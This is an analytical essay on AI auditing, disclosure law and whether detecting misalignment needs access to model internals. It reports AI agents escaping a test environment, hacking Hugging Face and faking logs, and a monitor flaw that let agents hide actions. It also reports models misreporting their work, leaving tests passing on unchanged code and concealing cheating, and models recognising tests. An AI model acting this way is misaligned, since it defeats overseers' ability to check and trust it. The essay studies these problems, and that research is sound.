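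These criticisms are especially serious for AI, because the safeguards assume a large community of experts who can see the same evidence. Economists from other parties can challenge a mistaken forecast about the effects of a tax because they have the same statistics. When a company examines its own unreleased model, outsiders may lack the evidence to disagree, so overlapping understanding and competition are weak safeguards for the facts at issue.

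The aims are also hard to separate from the facts. A legislature could decide in advance to tolerate a 1% chance of takeover but not 10%, and ask experts which side of the line a model falls on. If they answered "somewhere between 0.1% and 30%", the legislature would still have to decide what to do about the uncertainty, without help from its original instruction.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already knew that hot gas had got past the seals on earlier flights. The afternoon before the launch, they learned that the temperature might be around 26°F at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and one of that flight's joints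 had shown some of the worst leakage.

Chapter V of the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes what happened that evening. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. A NASA official said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify his concern when asked. When someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more.

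Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its staff were trying to prove that the motor would fail and were unable to do so.

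The officials with final authority over the launch knew nothing of this dispute. Stanley Reinartz, a project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to pass the matter to the next level. The officials also did not know that NASA had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, or that a manager at Marshall had waived the restriction six times in a row. The commission concluded that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

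The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a wider disagreement about the shuttle's safety. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

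Officials often cited past success as evidence of safety. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without losing a shuttle was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If management was right, it was almost 100%. Those 24 flights therefore gave little evidence about which estimate was right, even though the two differed by a factor of a thousand. The damaged seals were much better evidence. On the 53°F flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a cutting test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

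The case supports the reply quite well. The people closest to the hardware spotted the danger and recommended the right action in time, and the decision still went wrong. But their evidence fell short of proof, and experts did not always agree. Feynman also asked about the shuttle's main engines, a separate system that worked properly on the last flight. Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Even a perfectly rational official would have had to decide which estimate to believe.

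The failed reasoning was also that of a few managers. Better-informed voters could not have stopped the launch that night, because the argument was private. The accident is therefore better evidence for improving how organisations handle warnings than for improving public debate. NASA had no rival that would have launched in its place, so its officials could have prevented the accident without anyone else's agreement. Two AI developers in a race would face both the managers' problem and the problem in the game.

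### Who carries the finding

For society to respond to what experts detect, someone has to convey the finding to the people who decide. William Rogers, chairman of the Rogers Commission, told four senior shuttle officials that recommendations "were not fully understood by you or conveyed to you", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Whether deciders understand and believe a warning depends partly on how well they can judge experts, but it has to reach them first, and the people in between may have reasons not to pass it on. Thiokol's managers, for example, were dealing with an unhappy customer. The commission also found that NASA had played down the joint problems in management briefings as those problems grew.

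An AI company's staff would be in a similar position. A researcher who finds signs that a model has a hidden aim would report them to a manager, who may have a release date to meet and a competitor close behind. The evidence will probably be ambiguous, and Finnveden notes that ambiguity lets people believe what they prefer while still thinking they are seeking the truth. Anyone in the chain could honestly decide that the finding is too uncertain to pass on.

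Finnveden has suggested a non-partisan government agency that could do part of this work, by using AI to inform official decisions or by checking whether other AI systems in government are truth-seeking. He models it on the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on figures from the executive branch. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible, and none disagreed. But the office works on laws and budgets that Congress already knows about, and an agency of this kind could not ask a company for a finding it did not know existed.

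## The reply that public reasoning matters before anything is detected

A legislature can require companies to report whole classes of findings before anyone knows whether such findings exist. It can also protect employees who speak up and decide who may examine a model. These choices affect what experts can detect, so society has a role well before it responds to a finding. People are also sometimes right to take precautions against unconfirmed dangers, so a decision about a model need not always wait for detection.

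### What companies must report

California passed what Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

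- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

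Only the last of these can require a company to report a warning sign before harm occurs. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

The gap became obvious in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The clause on deception requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company has to make that judgement itself before it decides to report. The attack could therefore fall outside the clause, even though the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking, not of deception. The public learned of the break-in because the companies chose to disclose it.

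Even a reported incident may not become public, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records act. The state also doesn't routinely check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

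In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits of the leading developers' safety practices. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is defending his own bill, but the audits would at least have brought outsiders into the companies without waiting for an incident to qualify.

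OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. He argues in his complaint that the full extent of the risk is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI answers that it has published detailed reports and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

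Part of SB 53's purpose is to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois, where the measure is SB 315.

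The European Union's AI Act goes further on access by letting the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026. A regulator with this power does not have to rely on the company's goodwill, though it still needs staff who know what to look for.

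### Who may speak, and to whom

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. As passed, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who happens to find an alarming training log may therefore not be protected.

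The law also protects employees only if they disclose to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators. That omission could matter. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could make later findings less likely to leave the company, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

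### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, leaders of six companies signed a White House document promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator. These commitments are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

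An earlier trial suggests that such access can be useful. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, each placed a researcher at OpenAI for three weeks in July and August to test the system that monitors its agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

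Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed this but doubted that six people could audit a whole company. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice behind them.

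OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The assignments themselves are narrower:

| Organisation | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
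| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals and debugging of training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

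Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A critic in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo's agreement does contain some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

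METR thinks an investigation of a serious incident needs to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies have agreed to parts of this for some assessments, but they still decide which parts.

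These changes followed incidents that alarmed the public and politicians, and OpenAI ties its programme to the White House document. Public reasoning has therefore helped put specialists in positions where they can find problems. This raises the chance that someone sees evidence of a misaligned model and discloses it. It does much less to help them interpret that evidence correctly, because no law can give an auditor a method that nobody has invented. Goyal and colleagues also point to a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger body of outside auditors with more independence. Choosing between them is also a public decision, and it affects which mistakes people are likely to catch.

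### When a precaution is worth taking without the fact

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not a model is misaligned. Without it, a misaligned model would cause a loss L, and with it there would be no loss. If p is the probability that the model is misaligned, doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, so the precaution is worth taking when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose keeping a model off the internet during tests does 1 unit of harm and an escape by a misaligned model would do 100. The precaution is then justified if the probability of misalignment is above 1%. The auditors in the earlier example began with a 20% probability that a model was misaligned and ended at 78% if they flagged it or 7% if they cleared it. All three figures are above 1%, so the model should stay off the internet whatever the audit finds. If the precaution does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%, and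 the model should stay off the internet only if the auditors flag it.

The value of information is the amount by which learning something lowers the expected cost of the best decision. With the same audit and a loss of 100, it works out as follows:

| Cost of precaution | Threshold | Expected cost without audit | Expected cost with audit | Value of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
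| 10 | 10% | 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 50% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 90 | 90% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the fourth row, for example, people without an audit should skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of 20. With an audit, they take the precaution for the 18% of models it flags, which adds 9 to the expected loss. The misaligned models it misses, which are 6% of all models, add another 6, for a total of 15.

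The audit is most useful when the threshold is close to the starting probability, where people would otherwise find the decision hardest. If the threshold is below about 7% or above about 78%, the audit has no value because no result could change what people do. A better audit would be useful over a wider range of thresholds. A perfect audit would save 0.8 per model even in the first row, since people could drop the precaution for every model it cleared.

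The objection rests on the assumption that preventing takeover depends mostly on finding out which models are misaligned. This is roughly right for very disruptive precautions, such as a long halt to development. It is mostly wrong for less disruptive ones, such as isolating test environments, recording what agents do and keeping a working off switch, because better reasoning can get these adopted without a discovery about any particular model.

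Getting a company to take the precaution may require a law, because the company pays C but may bear only a small part of L. Suppose an escape costs society 100 but costs the company 2. The company's threshold for a precaution that costs 1 is then 50%, while society's is 1%. At a 20% probability of misalignment, the company will decline a precaution that everyone else should want, even if it reasons perfectly and agrees with them about the model. Legislators can require the precaution or make the company pay for the damage, and neither requires seeing the model's internals.

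### How strong the evidence has to be

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said people should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

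The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid this by reporting probabilities and leaving others to choose the threshold. An auditor could likewise report a 78% probability of misalignment instead of calling a model misaligned. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

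Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that scientists face this difficulty throughout their work, including when they choose methods and classify what they see. In one example, from studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and arrived at different tumour counts because some of the slides were borderline. Classifying the doubtful cases as tumours makes it less likely that a real danger will be missed, but raises more false alarms. Any probability calculated from the counts therefore depends on how the pathologists classified those cases.

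An alignment audit involves many such choices. Suppose a probe gives each model a score, and the auditors flag every model above a set line. In the worked example, they caught 70% of misaligned models and wrongly flagged 5% of aligned ones. If they lower the line, they might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%. A flagged model then has a 43% chance of being misaligned instead of 78%, and an unflagged one has about a 3% chance instead of 7%. If the precaution involves a loss of 10, the lower line is better, with an expected loss of 6.2 against 7.8. If it involves a loss of 50, the higher line is better, because a 43% chance of misalignment would no longer justify the precaution. The auditors cannot choose the better line from the technical evidence alone. They also need to know what people will do with the result and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

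So "we detected misalignment" is partly a value judgement. Whether a model has a hidden aim is a matter of fact, but auditors must decide how much evidence to require before they call it detected, and citizens have a legitimate say in that decision. SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" calls for the same kind of judgement, and a company with a release date to meet may interpret it differently from a regulator.

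People also have to agree on what they are testing for. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently. Vadlamani and colleagues think that AI safety is even less well defined than fairness, which leaves more room for two competent audits to reach opposite verdicts.

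### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. At present, an American developer can generally release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous enough to stop. If the burden shifted, the developer could release the model only after showing that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Drug companies already work under such a rule. NASA's contractors did too in principle, but on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that the booster would fail.

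Shifting the burden would matter even if everyone kept the same threshold. The developer holds most of the evidence about its model. When release is the default, it can keep that evidence private and go ahead, and a thorough investigation may only hurt it. If it had to make the case for release, it could not go ahead without presenting evidence, so it would have a reason to open its records and pay for better tests. It would also have a reason to choose tests that make the model look safe, so someone independent would still need to examine the case. SB 53 requires companies to publish their assessments and forbids false or misleading statements about risk, but it does not shift the burden in this way, because nobody has to approve a model before its release.

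How demanding this would be depends on the threshold. In the worked example, a model that the audit clears still has a 7% chance of being misaligned, so a developer relying on that audit could meet a threshold of 10% but not 1%, however carefully it had trained the model. The companies told NPR that evaluation science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. Until that changes, a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on the models it covered.

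### Low thresholds and the starting probability

The rule becomes alarming when L is very large. If a takeover would be a million times worse than the cost of a precaution, the threshold is one in a million. Nobody can show that a new AI model is that safe, and it would be hard to show for a new virus laboratory or perhaps even a new social network. People who applied the rule to every disaster they could imagine might forbid almost any technology.

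Part of the answer is that a precaution has to work. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL), so a ban that everyone evades may not be worthwhile even if C is small. The rule also compares each precaution with going without it, so a tiny probability that justifies keeping logs may fall far short of justifying a ban. But this doesn't fully remove the problem, because with a large enough L, even a ban with a high C and a low e passes the test. Most people would want a reason to take the probability seriously before applying the rule. AI developers have supplied some reasons. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents at major companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, although none of them came close to a takeover.

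Precautions can also cause harm. A pause may delay medical advances, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose that a precaution itself adds a probability q of the same loss L. Its expected cost is then C + qL, and the rule becomes

p > C/L + q.

If q is 10%, a threshold of 1% rises to 11%. An audit that moves the probability to either 7% or 78% then determines the decision again, because those results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Detection therefore matters again, as the objector claims. But estimating q mostly requires judgments about rivals, governments and markets, on which AI engineers have no special authority.

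The most serious difficulty is that the 20% starting probability of misalignment was invented. Suppose the right figure is 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold for taking the precaution. A flag from the same auditors raises it to about 6.6%, and a clean result lowers it to less than 0.2%. People should now skip the precaution unless the auditors flag the model, so the decision to take even a precaution worth taking at a 1% risk can depend on what specialists find. To know whether they are in this position, people need an estimate of how often training produces misaligned models, which is a technical question.

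Outsiders can follow some of the arguments about takeover risk, as the public discussion between Hubinger and his critics suggests. But much of the evidence comes from inside the companies. For METR's report, which includes 44 incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a great deal of unpublished information. A legislature deciding on precautions for all powerful models still needs this kind of evidence, but only about the class as a whole, and it does not have to wait for a verdict on each model.

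## How far detection depends on access to internals and training data

The objection and the replies to it first differ on detection. Outsiders can do some of the searching for hidden aims themselves if questioning a model is often sufficient to find them, but must wait for people with access to the model's internals and training records if only those people can. Researchers can test this by planting an aim in a model and comparing how well auditors with different kinds of access find it.

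### An auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and had teams try to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only prompt the model and read its replies did not.

This is what the objection predicts, since the losing team was presumably no less expert and lacked only access. But the winners had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not separate the value of one from the value of the other. If the training data contained passages that gave the objective away, someone could have found it by searching the text, without studying the model's activations. This matters for open-weight models, which usually come without their training data. The model was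 also certain to have a hidden objective, whereas a real audit may have nothing to find.

Later studies make the advantage of access look less reliable. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed black-box ones. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours, found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. As Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) report in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, an auditor can fail to work out what a model is doing even when a tool has extracted informative material from inside it.

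### Three audits with adjustable access

Goyal and colleagues varied access in much finer steps, training probes to carry out an audit rather than comparing teams. They changed how much of the target model each probe could use, how many queries it had, and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. The probes that estimated these gaps had 500 to 200,000 parameters and used 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With the least access, a probe received only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, and with the most, it also received the activations of all three hidden layers. For reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10.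 Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so it can be measured by querying the model. On tasks like this, an outsider who can run enough queries could do about as well as an insider.

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues took 1,500 small classifiers and, for half of the answers, secretly substituted the model's answer to a different input. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

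Probes that had only the predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Detection therefore depended on access to more than the predictions, but even with all of this information the average probe scored about 0.69, which is still unreliable. The researchers had chosen plausible substitute answers, so the predictions alone were useless as evidence. This made the test hard on purpose, but a company that wanted to mislead an auditor would choose plausible answers too.

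The third task comes closest to a search for misalignment. It used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks one of them whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction, which the probe never receives, tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer to a statement that the model otherwise gets right counts as a lie. The average scores were:

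| What the probe could use | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model, and full access added 0.21. On Google's Gemma, they scored 0.91, and full access added 0.08. A rule on auditors' access based on Gemma would therefore give them too little access to Mistral's model, though extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers there.

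The step from 0.90 to 0.98 may look small, but it matters a good deal when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are lies, and the auditors set their threshold so that they wrongly flag 1% of honest replies. If the suspicion scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the share of lies they catch is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(A) − 2.33),

where A is the AUROC and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

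| AUROC | Lies caught | Share of flagged replies that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 72% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.67 | 4% | 4% |

The bottom row is close to useless. Even with full access and all the transcripts, Goyal and colleagues' probes averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. In one of the new settings, a model denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. There the probes did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, and those that used hidden layers did slightly worse than those that had only the reply and its word probabilities.

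Training the probes on more transcripts of the familiar lie also tended to worsen their performance on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details of the training situation, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. More computing power raised the score on new lies by only 0.03 on average.

More access to the model's internals would not solve this, because the probes already had every layer the researchers offered. Researchers still lack a method for identifying what different lies have in common. An auditor searching for an unknown aim would be in an even worse position, because probes learn from labelled examples and nobody has labelled examples of lies that serve an undiscovered aim. The experiments also leave out the model's training data, so they cannot show how much access to it would have helped.

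### Biases planted in medical models

In a setup closer to a full investigation, Wang and colleagues trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of three biases when answering medical questions. The biases were towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. The training rewarded only the final answers, so any reasoning that a model later wrote out came from its original training and could mention the bias or leave it out.

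The auditor was another language model. It started with ten answers in which the bias had appeared, and could then question the suspect model for up to 15 turns. It could also spend two turns at a time on one of three white-box tools:

- Honesty steering adds a pattern associated with truthful statements to the model's activations, so that the auditor can compare the altered reply with the ordinary one.
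- The Jacobian lens translates the activations at each layer into words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into recurring patterns, each with a short label, and lists the strongest.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit 163 biased models three times each, and another language model scored the auditor's account of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on race, then gender, then age. All three tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its average score on age by 0.21.

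The tools could reveal a lot when they worked. On a question about an Asian patient, the Jacobian lens picked up "minimal" and "minimizing" next to the mention of race in one model, which pointed directly to the preference for cautious treatment. In another model with the same bias, it picked up only the patient's race on the same question.

Without tools, the auditor's performance correlated strongly (0.79) with whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. For some models, reading the reasoning was a good substitute for examining their internals. For others, the reasoning did not mention the bias, and the tools did not reliably make up for that. The auditor had the same choice of tools for all three biases, so differences in access cannot explain why honesty steering helped with the race bias but hurt with the age bias. The auditor needed better methods. It also started with ten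 examples of the problem that someone had already collected, an advantage no real auditor would have.

### How natural a planted aim is

Researchers deliberately train some models to have a flaw and call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Wang and colleagues mainly studied whether these models are realistic enough, and found that the usual ways of making them can make audits either too easy or too hard.

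Experiments that plant a behaviour in a model may exaggerate how much access to its internals helps detection, because some planted behaviours are too easy to find. Julian Minder and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow subject leaves a readable trace in its activations, so a white-box tool can identify the subject almost at once. A model that acquired the same behaviour in ordinary training might carry no such trace.

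Other models are too damaged to audit properly. The models in one published set have a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained some of them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and these could no longer give any explanation when asked, which made questioning them look less useful than it should. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a different method, and the models recovered much of their ability to reason and converse normally. The more general ability a model regained, the better one white-box tool worked on it. Results for the medical models were mixed. The race-biased models that had kept more of their medical ability revealed more of their bias, but the gender-biased models that conversed more normally revealed less.

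Their remedy is to blend the biased model with the original one:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W_b,

where W₀ stands for the original weights, W_b for the biased ones, and q for the share of the biased model in the mixture. In one model with the age bias, they could lower q from 1 to 0.8 without making the bias any less frequent, while the model's medical knowledge and style of reasoning moved back towards the original's.

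Wang and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues, in their 2025 auditing game, reported how often the model showed the planted behaviour but not how well it kept its general knowledge, conversational ability or natural style of reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell whether the game overstated or understated the advantage of access.

Blending makes a planted aim less conspicuous, but a researcher still chose the aim, could state it in a sentence, and installed it through brief extra training. The aims Hubinger worries about would develop over long training on real tasks, and nobody would have a statement of them to check the auditor's answer against.

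### Faults that a user noticed

In Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes faults that nobody planted in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He used the models for difficult research and programming, often leaving them to work alone for long periods, and did not examine their internals. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they plainly had not, and that on very hard tasks they often cheated without making this clear.

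In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the conversion, it answered that it had not. Another time, he asked a model to merge several attempts at a task, and it did not mention that one of them blatantly cheated. It acknowledged this immediately when he asked, but he had already wasted time on the merged version.

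Opus 4.5 scored best on the automated audit Leike described. Greenblatt found both models much more misaligned in use than he would have expected from Anthropic's published assessments. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual way of using the models and partly to Anthropic tuning them to its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may explain some of the rest. Anthropic's staff had full access to the models, yet an outsider noticed misalignment that their published measures had not shown.

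But unlike a typical member of the public, Greenblatt studies AI risk for a living and can check whether difficult work is any good. A customer who lacks the expertise, and perhaps the time, to check may accept the model's cheerful summary and never find out that half the job is missing.

Greenblatt also admits that he often can't tell misalignment from a lack of ability. His best guess is that training on tasks that are hard to grade rewarded models for appearing to succeed, and left them with a messy mix of habits that had earned reward. He doesn't think they have coherent hidden goals or are sabotaging work on purpose. If he is right, these faults are not much like a planted aim, and an auditor searching for one secret objective could find nothing wrong with a model that has many small tendencies to make its work look better than it is.

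His account therefore shows that some misalignment is visible from outside, but leaves open whether outsiders could notice a model that behaved well whenever anyone could check. In April he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about what a good answer is, which are also the tasks where users are least able to notice it. He also thinks stronger versions of this behaviour could eventually lead to a takeover, if models learned to pursue apparent success over longer periods and to tamper with whatever people use to judge success.

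### Tests that a model recognises

The International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some models already recognise tests and behave differently in them, which weakens black-box evidence.

To see how this affects the evidence, suppose again that 20% of models are misaligned and that 98% of aligned models pass a test. This time the test is a good one. Of the misaligned models that don't recognise it, 60% fail, while those that do recognise it behave well and pass. The figures are invented.

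| Misaligned models that recognise the test | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model is misaligned if it passes | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 9% | 88% |
| Half | 70% | 15% | 79% |
| 90% | 94% | 19% | 43% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 0% |

A pass cuts the chance of misalignment by more than half in the first row, but it is no evidence of alignment in the last row, where the only models that fail are aligned ones that made a mistake. Better questions would not help in that case. The testers would have to make the test harder to recognise or find a different kind of evidence.

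Someone who sees only the results also cannot tell which row describes the models, largely because they lack access. Anthropic could estimate the effect using Opus 4.5's internals. It also removed the dataset behind much of this awareness, which is the clearest case so far of training records mattering in their own right. But white-box methods measure only the awareness that researchers know how to look for, so even Anthropic cannot be sure which row describes its models.

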